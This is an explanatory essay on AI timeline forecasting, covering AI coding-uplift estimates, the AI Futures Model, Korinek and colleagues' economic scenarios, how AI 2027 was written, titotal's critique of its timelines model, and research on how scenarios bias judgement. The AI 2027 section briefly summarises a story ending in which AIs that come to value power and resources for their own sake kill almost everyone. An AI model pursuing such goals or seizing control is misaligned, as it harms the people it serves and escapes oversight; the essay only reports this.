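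A METR study found that AI currently speeds up programmers by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' estimates averaged a factor of 4. Kwa (2026) instead estimated the effect from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that AI coding tools have more than doubled researchers' total output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, and the assumption about the new code is a large one, since AI can easily produce long or unimportant code.

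The doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold, doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model in the comparison, Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. If employees always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor, the error cancels out of the doubling time but remains in the present uplift. The surveys also report different statistics, with a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool in the earlier one and a geometric mean in the later one. Anyone who distrusts these surveys enough to start from an uplift of 1.2 also loses the main evidence for a five-month doubling time, so the wait could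 be well over 33 months.

Uplift minus one is the natural quantity to extrapolate because, in METR's small model, it grows at a steady rate when effective compute does. If AI does its share of the work, f, almost instantly, the uplift is 1/(1 − f), and the equation for f then makes uplift minus one equal to (C × S / E)^v. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, METR's range for v implies that uplift minus one doubles about every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end of that range, perhaps partly because it covers only coding, which AI is automating sooner, while METR's figure covers all AI research.

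### From the model's output to a published forecast

At the AI Futures Project, each author makes a forecast by adjusting the model's output. In December, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo's adjustment moved the median from 2029 to 2030.

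In August, the model run with Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier, to reflect how closely events had followed *AI 2027*. These adjustments are reasonable, since everybody involved knows the model is incomplete, but a reader who sees only the final curve cannot tell how much the forecaster's judgement changed it.

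The forecasts have also changed between versions. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, though the December post had put both starting dates a few months later. The April update added results from new AI models and shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. The August revision, still the latest in late November according to the AI Futures Project's website, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

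Changing a model's equations can shift its forecast more than new data can. The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the timelines model published with *AI 2027*, mostly because it represented AI's effect on research differently. Monte Carlo runs of the earlier model could not have shown the effect of this change, because they all used the earlier representation.

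Since August, the forecasts have been explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, though some authors had assumed there would be none. If a government pause on AI development in 2027 delayed the Automated Coder, the delay would not count against the new forecasts. Predicting when the milestone will actually arrive therefore also requires a judgement about politics.

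### Adding the economy

The AI Futures Model leaves out most of the wider economy. Erdil and colleagues had tried to include it in *GATE* (2025), which they call an integrated assessment model, like those used in climate research. Epoch AI, the research institute that published it, describes a loop in which investment pays for more computing power, AI becomes more capable and automates more work, and the extra output funds more investment. Like Davidson, Erdil and colleagues estimated the compute needed for AGI by comparison with the brain. With median parameters, *GATE* puts AGI in 2034. Its AI and economic forecasts depend on each other, so an error in either affects the other.

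Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, cut this loop. They stipulate three paths for AI from mid-2026 to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme change, and use a model of the US economy to calculate what each would do to growth, wages and unemployment. Five inputs describe AI in production:

- m, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects
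- d, the share of the work on those tasks that people actually do with AI
- a, the productivity gain on that work, as a natural logarithm
- ψ, the share of AI use that replaces a worker rather than helping one
- ρ, the number of new human tasks created for each task automated

The paths for m and d start at measured values, 14% for m and 10% for d, then follow S-shaped curves to the 2030 values that the authors chose.

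The model compares an economy with AI to the same economy without it. The symbol Δ stands for the gap between the two, and a gap of 0.05 in logarithms means about 5%. Before AI, workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital 40%. The main approximate equations are:

ΔTFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Δwage ≈ m × d × a − (0.4 / 0.6) × Δr

Δlabour share ≈ −(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + 0.5 × ψ × m × d × a − 0.5 × (0.4 / 0.6) × Δr

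Δoutput per worker = Δwage − Δlabour share

TFP is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and r is the cost of renting capital. The 0.5 reflects an assumption that tasks complement one another, so when AI makes some tasks cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the others.

In the substantial scenario, m is 0.30, d is 0.40 and a is 0.45. AI therefore does or assists 12% of all work, and TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. Automation also increases demand for machines and data centres, and because investors cannot supply them at once, renting capital costs about 4.5% more. The average wage rises by 0.054 − 0.030 = 0.024. With ψ at 0.75 and ρ at 0.25, the labour share falls by 0.062 in log terms, from 60% to about 56% of income, and output per worker rises by 0.024 + 0.062 = 0.086, or about 9%. In the exact solution,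 which also accounts for unemployment, GDP is 8.3% above the path without AI.

In the model, unemployment comes from friction in the labour market. Each year, the pay of cognitive workers, such as managers, programmers and office staff, moves only halfway to the level at which firms would employ everyone. Firms lay off workers they no longer want at the current wage. Those workers must look for other jobs, often in occupations where they have no experience, and the search is harder in the more extreme scenarios.

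| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stipulated for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces workers (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Calculated for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
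| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI. Workers receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, which equals about 60% of output without AI. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Average wages still rise, because workers outside cognitive jobs become scarce and much better paid.

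Two assumptions about the economy affect the results of the extreme scenario almost as much as AI does. The first is how readily investors add capital. If they are slow to add it, the average wage ends up 9.2% below the path without AI, and if capital is available without limit at an unchanged return, the wage ends up 30.1% above that path. The second is how fast cognitive wages adjust. If they adjust at once, they fall by 42.2% and 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If they adjust very slowly, they rise by 2.8%, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. In the model, cognitive workers therefore lose either way, but whether they lose pay or jobs depends on the speed of wage adjustment, for which Korinek and colleagues find no agreed value.

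### Why the economic scenarios are a hybrid

Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. They chose the 2030 values to span the range of published estimates. The modest case is close to the low estimates of the economist Daron Acemoglu and the OECD, and the extreme case resembles studies of rapid growth from AGI and narratives such as *AI 2027*. The path of AI is therefore an assumed set of numbers, like the growth rates in Shell's Surge scenario, and the model calculates only what follows from them.

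Each path also comes with a short story. In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive page based on the paper, the modest scenario resembles the arrival of the internet, and the extreme one would probably need AI that improves itself. The equations don't include this self-improvement. Research in the model makes people more productive but does not make AI better, and the authors say the value they chose for a already includes any gains from self-improvement. A reader could replace self-improvement in the story with cheaper chips or a better algorithm without changing any result.

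However, the model can contradict a story's claims about the economy, such as the claim that AI would quickly speed up growth by producing new ideas if it took over half of cognitive work. In the model's extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in 2030 than without AI, because research still depends on physical work and takes decades to pay off. Most of the extra growth comes from automating existing tasks. Several economists who reviewed the draft thought this understates how much AI could speed up research. Others thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, or that the modest one is already too low given the data so far.

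Users can also supply the AI path themselves. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. They ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. This range looks like the output of a Monte Carlo simulation, but it shows how much the respondents disagree, not how probable any outcome is.

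## Which came first in AI 2027, the story or the numbers?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, almost nine months before it released the AI Futures Model. *AI 2027* is a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AIs learn to do all of its coding. They then take over its research, and by the end of the year they are far better than people at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, its AIs turn out to be safe, and people survive.

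Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Scott Alexander, one of the story's authors, wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the supplements turn it from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". The authors modelled the computing figures first and then wrote the results into the story, but the date in the title came mostly from one author's judgement.

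### How the authors wrote it

AI 2027 began as the sequel to a story. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an account of AI's next few years and promised to continue it to 2027 and beyond. OpenAI then hired Kokotajlo, who could not speculate freely in public while working there. After leaving in 2024, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

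Eli Lifland described how AI 2027 was written in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. He wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the compute and security forecasts. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

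Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again. They were not aiming for any particular ending, and the first one they reached was the disaster. They wrote the hopeful branch afterwards, from roughly the same premises.

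Comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work, shaped the drafts. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted out how companies and governments might respond to advanced AI. On an earlier version of its website, the AI Futures Project wrote that its draft endings drew on what tended to happen in these exercises, whose players included policymakers from Washington and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

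Writing forwards makes it hard to say how likely the finished story is. An author who always picks the most probable next event will produce a future that is too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). AI 2027 therefore includes some improbable events, and Lifland now suspects it includes too few.

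The authors also tried for a while to write a good ending in which people needed much longer than a few months to make AI safe. They gave up because they could not find geopolitical assumptions that allowed such a long delay and seemed realistic. In the good ending they published, people have only a few months to test their AIs and cannot be sure the work has succeeded.

### What each supplement did to the story

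After publication, readers on a forum argued about whether the supplements had shaped the story at all. After comparing memories with Lifland, Kokotajlo replied that the team had worked on both at once for months, editing each in response to the other, and then went through the supplements one by one. This account relies on memory, but the team had little reason to invent it, because it describes a smaller role for the models than their place beside the story suggests. Lifland gave a largely similar account on AXRP.

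The team made a first version of the compute supplement in early 2024 and copied figures from it, and from later versions, straight into the story. They could do this at almost any stage because, as Lifland says, adjusting these figures rarely changed anything else by much. The supplement used most directly in the story therefore had little influence on the plot.

The goals supplement is a list of hypotheses, not a simulation, but it settled one of the main plot points. The authors realised that they did not know what their AIs would want, so they wrote out the possibilities and chose the one they thought most likely. In it, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The list therefore came before this part of the story, although the AI Futures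 Project's website suggests the opposite order when it says that the supplement "justifies that assumption" about AIs having the wrong goals.

In the story, China steals OpenBrain's most advanced model in early 2027. The security research confirmed that such a theft was likely and influenced what the authors wrote about cyberattacks, but it did not lead to large changes.

The takeoff work influenced the story more early on than later. An early practice scenario, which the authors mostly discarded, followed a simplified version of Tom Davidson's takeoff model. Later takeoff research helped them decide which milestones to include and how much each would speed up AI research. For each step, they estimated how long people would need without the new AI's help, then divided by the speed-up from that AI. Lifland's example, given from memory, is that people might take three years to get from a superhuman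 coder to an AI that surpasses people at all AI research. If the superhuman coder makes research five times faster, the step takes about seven months (36 months ÷ 5 = 7.2 months). Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland is sure whether these estimates changed the pace of the story. They used the later versions mostly as a rough check on whether the story was reasonable.

The timelines model was also mostly a sanity check, partly because moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Research that the authors did early could shape the plot, but by the time they finished later research, the story was usually hard to change.

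### How 2027 went from median to mode

When the authors began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. AIs were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and companies had barely begun to train them on such tasks. Kokotajlo thought that a few more tenfold increases in this training might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI would reach the maximum score later than 2027 if the current trend continued. A crude forerunner of the timelines model also informed the date.

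Further modelling and new evidence then moved Kokotajlo's median later, to 2028. Lifland's moved earlier, from the mid-2030s to about 2031, partly because METR had published its time horizons. They considered setting the story a year later but left its dates unchanged because they decided that rewriting it would take too long and would not change its implications.

By publication, 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) in Kokotajlo's forecast, but no longer the median. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a forum version of the timelines supplement, shows that the two can be years apart. It forecasts the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. The story reaches this milestone in March 2027. The supplement's forecasters gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033,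 with upper ranges extending to 2040 or past 2050, yet every forecast from their models had 2027 among the most likely years. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes the 2028 median to Nikola Jurkovic, the 2030 median to Lifland, and the 2033 median to FutureSearch, the forecasting company where Schwarz works.

A long tail of late dates pulls the median past the mode, as the long tail did in the data-centre simulation. The mode can also be unlikely. If someone gives a milestone an 18% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance of arriving in any other year, 2027 is the mode, even though their forecast implies an 82% chance that it will not arrive that year.

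The site mentioned from the start, but only in a footnote, that the authors' median was "somewhat longer" than the story's date and that the story "depicts something like our mode". *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reproduces the footnote. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page to prevent misunderstandings. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians had been somewhat later.

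Confusion continued after the AI Futures Model came out. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old mode with the new model's output at median settings. The project admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved two years later over this period, from 2028 to 2030, but anyone who started from the 2027 in the title would count three. Lifland thinks the title is one reason readers paid more attention to the exact year than the authors had expected.

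### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

If the timelines model was a check on the story, its value depends on how well it could detect a wrong date. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods. The simpler one extends METR's time horizons until AI can do coding tasks long enough for it to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland gave a 45% weight to a curve on which every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, 45% to one on which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10% to one on which each takes more.

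In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of this model and its code. The most striking point concerned the curve with shortening doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction α. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

T = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 − α) gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one therefore leaves only that term:

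T − (1 − α)T = T₀

αT = T₀

T = T₀ / α

The supplement's central values were 4.5 months for T₀ and 0.1 for α, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The current time horizon does not appear in the formula, so the curve reaches infinity on the same day whether AI can now do tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Counting from April 2025, that day is in January 2029, without allowing for AI speeding up research.

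The curve also makes the finishing line matter less. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. Starting from the supplement's 15 minutes, the two requirements give these results:

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
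| Six weeks of work (about 250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work (about 20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This delays the superhuman coder by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only 8 months if each doubling is faster than the last.

Another reader ran the published simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, because a low start matters a great deal on the curve with constant doublings, but the most likely arrival date, or mode, was still the middle of 2026. The authors had defended the story's date as their mode, which was the part of the forecast that responded least to how capable AI actually was.

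On this curve the date depends on T₀ and α. METR's measurements give some guide to T₀, though the supplement's range of 2.5 to 9 months puts the infinite horizon anywhere from 25 to 90 months away. There was much less evidence for the value of α. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 would shorten the wait from 90 months to 30. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had set α at 0.1, so that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, because it seemed "roughly reasonable". The original simulation used that value in every run, so its spread of dates included no uncertainty about α.

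The 45-month result applies to one curve in one of the supplement's two methods, as published in April 2025. Lifland gave α a range of values the following month, and the AI Futures Model has since replaced the whole model.

### The reply

Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, accept the mathematics but object to lowering the starting horizon without changing anything else. In their view, the doubling time depends on AI's capability, so anyone who assumes a weaker AI must also assume slower doublings. For example, a horizon of about one second is ten doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first doubling from one second would take 12.9 months (4.5 ÷ 0.9¹⁰), and the horizon would become infinite after 129 months instead of 45.

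This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, because the starting point matters again, through the doubling time. But it does not help determine α, and titotal showed that METR's data cannot determine it either. Titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points, the supplement's type and a gentler one that also speeds up over time, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted almost equally well, yet by 2030 the supplement's type gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

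The case for shortening doublings is therefore mostly conceptual. One argument is that an AI better than people at every length of task would have an infinite horizon. Another, from Lifland and colleagues, is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires many separate pieces of specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction. Those skills help with every long task, so the later doubling should need less additional progress. Titotal doubts that this applies to current AI, which learns from large numbers of examples, because examples of year-long projects are much rarer than examples of short ones.

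To test the shape of the curve, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without looking at what the answers implied for α. The estimates suggested that the curve speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. Lifland found no better curve that was equally simple, so the AI Futures Model kept it, with a median α of 0.08. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, that change would lengthen the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56. Lifland also became more confident that doublings get shorter, and raised the weight on such curves from 45% to about 90%.

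### Errors that the check had hidden

Even when each doubling takes less time than the last, the central values do not produce a superhuman coder by March 2027, 23 months after publication. The table's earliest result is 29 months. Much of the remaining speed-up came from a separate part of the model, in which AI accelerates the research that improves AI.

Titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it put the speed-up from AI at about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made software progress 3% to 30% faster from 2022 to 2024. Lifland and colleagues traced the problem to a bug. The speed-up was supposed to grow from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant to apply steady percentage growth only to the part above 1, which is AI's contribution, but the code applied it to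 the whole number. Halfway through, the published model therefore had research running at 3.06 times its normal speed (√(1.1 × 8.5)) instead of the intended 1.87 times (1 + √(0.1 × 7.5)).

Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later. The authors also corrected other problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements. Together the changes moved the median for the simpler method, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

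The supplement's other method starts by forecasting when AI will reach a high score on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research. The write-up includes a curve fitted to past scores, but Titotal found that the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had supplied, some of them well outside the curve's range. Lifland and colleagues defend adjusting a fitted trend by judgement, but they have since made clear that the forecasts did not come from the curve alone, and they dropped RE-Bench from the next model.

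A chart on the site showed a curve rising from past time horizons to a superhuman coder in early 2027, but it had a more basic problem as a check. Titotal pointed out that the curve did not come from the model. Lifland and colleagues confirm that they drew a simplified curve and set it to reach the superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the story. They later found a bug that made the curve rise too fast in 2025. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to be 15% easier than the one before, but the code applied a similar rule to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm.

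When METR published results for newer AIs, Alexander and Kokotajlo pointed out that the results were close to the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to be sure. Lifland and colleagues argue that using the wrong curve weakened their own case. The model's central path to March 2027 was lower in 2025, so the new results would have been above it and looked like stronger evidence of fast progress. That is a fair point about the pace of progress in 2025, but the authors had chosen the curve to arrive in early 2027, so the fact that it did is not evidence for that date.

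### What passing the check was worth

A check gives information only if it could have contradicted the story. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that 2027 is a realistic date, and a model would support the date 95% of the time if it were realistic and 80% of the time if it weren't. The model's support should then raise the reader's confidence only to 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). If the model would support an unrealistic date only 20% of the time, its support should raise the reader's confidence to 83%.

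Kokotajlo has said that he and his co-authors would have rewritten the story if the timelines model's results had made 2027 seem implausible to them. That test is easy to pass, because a year can be plausible with a probability well under half. The corrected model still gives about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so the story would pass even now. The model's results did conflict with the story's original premise that 2027 was the median, and the authors responded by changing their median while leaving the story set in 2027.

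A different model could have contradicted the story's timeline. According to titotal, if METR's long-run trend continued, AI would reach Jurkovic's required horizon in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. The result of the check therefore depended heavily on how much weight the authors gave to doubling times getting shorter. FutureSearch's forecasters were a partial safeguard, since they chose their own settings and reached later medians. They still had 2027 among their most likely years, but they used the same models, and the nanosecond experiment showed that the simpler one could easily produce an early mode.

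Lifland and colleagues reply that nobody can avoid guessing when AGI will arrive, for example when deciding whether to spend three years at law school, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third-party response, praises titotal's critique but defends using imperfect models on similar grounds. Publishing the code also let outsiders find errors that the authors had missed, which would not have been possible if the forecast had rested on intuition alone. But none of this makes the model independent evidence for the story's date, and the timelines supplement now opens with a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

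Titotal's most useful test was to run the model backwards and compare it with what had already happened. Lifland and colleagues could not change the historical record to fit their story, so the model could fail this test, and the published version did. They acknowledge that they had not tried the test before publication and would have found the bug if they had.

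## Do vivid stories and precise numbers mislead?

A scenario can change its readers' judgement in ways its makers didn't intend. Many readers of *AI 2027*, for example, took the year in its title for a forecast. Psychologists have tested how stories and numbers affect people's estimates, and their results are relevant to both narrative-first and model-first scenarios.

### Why added detail makes an event seem likelier

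An event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. If 30 in every 100 men have had a heart attack, at most 30 in 100 can be over 55 and have had one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the mistake of judging the narrower event more probable. They published a long series of experiments on it in 1983.

In one experiment, students read about a man picked at random for a health survey. Most (58%) wrongly judged it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than simply that he had had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a second, unrelated person, 29% made the error. Age helps to explain a heart attack only if both belong to the same person, so about half of the errors seem to have come from the kind of causal link that storylines are made of.

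Experts made the same kind of error. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% and the second's averaged 0.47%, although the second scenario includes the suspension and so can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

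Critics have asked whether such answers come from bad reasoning or from a different reading of the statements. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that the answer is a fallacy only if the person understood the broader statement to include the narrower one. Someone who sees "a heart attack" beside "a heart attack and over 55" may take the first to mean a younger man. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this cannot explain the Istanbul result, because each group of forecasters saw only one statement. People might also have confused the chance of both events with the chance of one event given the other. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by asking some students what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack. These students answered 59% on average, while students who had committed the fallacy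 estimated that 45% of all men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The students who committed the fallacy were therefore not simply answering the wrong question, though the higher figure may have raised their estimates.

The two groups' estimates in Istanbul conflict, but the result doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps the first group never thought of Poland and would have raised its 0.14% if somebody had mentioned it. A story can correct an estimate that was too low or inflate one that was about right. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using them as the main way to judge probability, because an analyst can make a forecast more convincing by adding plausible causes, even though each one can only make it less probable.

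Simple changes to the question reduced the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the combined event. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when the question referred to 100 men instead of percentages. Readers of *AI 2027* could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI takes over coding by the end of 2027, and in how many of those China also steals the leading model.

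### One story, then several

Imagining an outcome can by itself make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then rated the victory they had imagined as more likely.

Experts with real decisions to make respond to stories too. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops for three American transport agencies that were choosing among investments such as highways, rail lines and ports. Before each workshop, the experts recorded what they would recommend and, at two of the agencies, how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one scenario of the next 30 years. The experts read it, watched a video about it, discussed it in a group and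 judged how useful each investment would be in that future.

After this session, the experts at an ocean port changed 71% of their judgements. Overall, 47% of the changes favoured the investment in question, but the figure was 63% for investments the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so a different assignment would have changed some of the advice the port received. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

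Next, the experts saw all the scenarios and heard how each group had judged the investments. At the port, their average confidence was 81.4%, almost the same as before the workshop (81.1%). At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion with other experts, rather than the scenarios, may have caused part of this change.

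Phadnis and colleagues review earlier experiments on how scenarios affect confidence, which had conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges around their estimates after working with scenarios, which suggests less confidence. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. Schoemaker's students had chosen issues they knew, and his study had no control group.

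### Probabilities that add up to more than one

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts for about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are readier to doubt themselves. Foxes forecast better and, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, learned more from surprises. They changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory prescribed, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. If the evidence called for raising a probability from 20% to 60%, a typical fox would raise it to about 44% and a typical hedgehog to about 28%.

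After experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises thought through alternative futures in detail, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over one. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book describes this as the danger of being open-minded. An expert who can see how each future might come about is tempted to raise its probability without lowering the others.

Suppose an expert gives three such futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then raises them to 60%, 45% and 35% after imagining each in detail. These total 140%, and dividing by 1.4 to restore the sum leaves 43%, 32% and 25%. The exercise has still moved probability from the most likely future to the other two, which improves the estimates only if the expert was too sure of the most likely one. The adjustment for intelligence analysts described earlier corrects the total in much the same way, and neither method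 can show whether the original estimate was too confident.

### Where scenario work helps

Other experiments found benefits. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional planning tools did. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Analysing several scenarios helped them switch, though how much depended on how well they had been doing.

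According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters tunnel vision and anchoring is mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from what participants had to do after the exercise. When asked for a probability, people tended to give a higher one to whatever they had just imagined. Adding more stories did not help in Tetlock's exercises, because each story raised the probability people gave to its own outcome. People who had to choose or revise a plan did better when they considered several futures, because a plan that looks good in one future may fail in another.

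The same mechanism may be at work in both cases. Scenario analysis helped the players in the business game by strengthening their belief in a new strategy. A story that makes an alternative easier to believe is useful to somebody stuck with a failing plan, even if it makes the alternative seem somewhat too likely. For a forecaster, that overestimate is an error. None of these experiments followed a real organisation long enough to show whether its decisions turned out better.

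### Precise numbers and trust in models

A number can mislead by being more exact than the evidence behind it, which is known as false precision. Sarma and colleagues give an example from surveys of AI researchers. In the latest large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. In a survey one year earlier, it was 2060, and wording the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The latest survey's median for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to work, was 2116. Quoting 2047 alone leaves out variations that cover decades.

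Precise forecasts can be more accurate than vague ones. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues reported on hundreds of thousands of probability estimates from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the estimates to broad bands, like those intelligence agencies attach to words such as "likely", made them less accurate, especially for the best forecasters. Those forecasters answered short-term questions and soon learned whether they had been right, but nobody forecasting the arrival of human-level AI has had that feedback.

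Some of the numbers in a model are based on people's impressions. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% is out of date. But a similar misjudgment would also distort the surveys of Anthropic's staff that the AI Futures Project used to set its uplift parameters.

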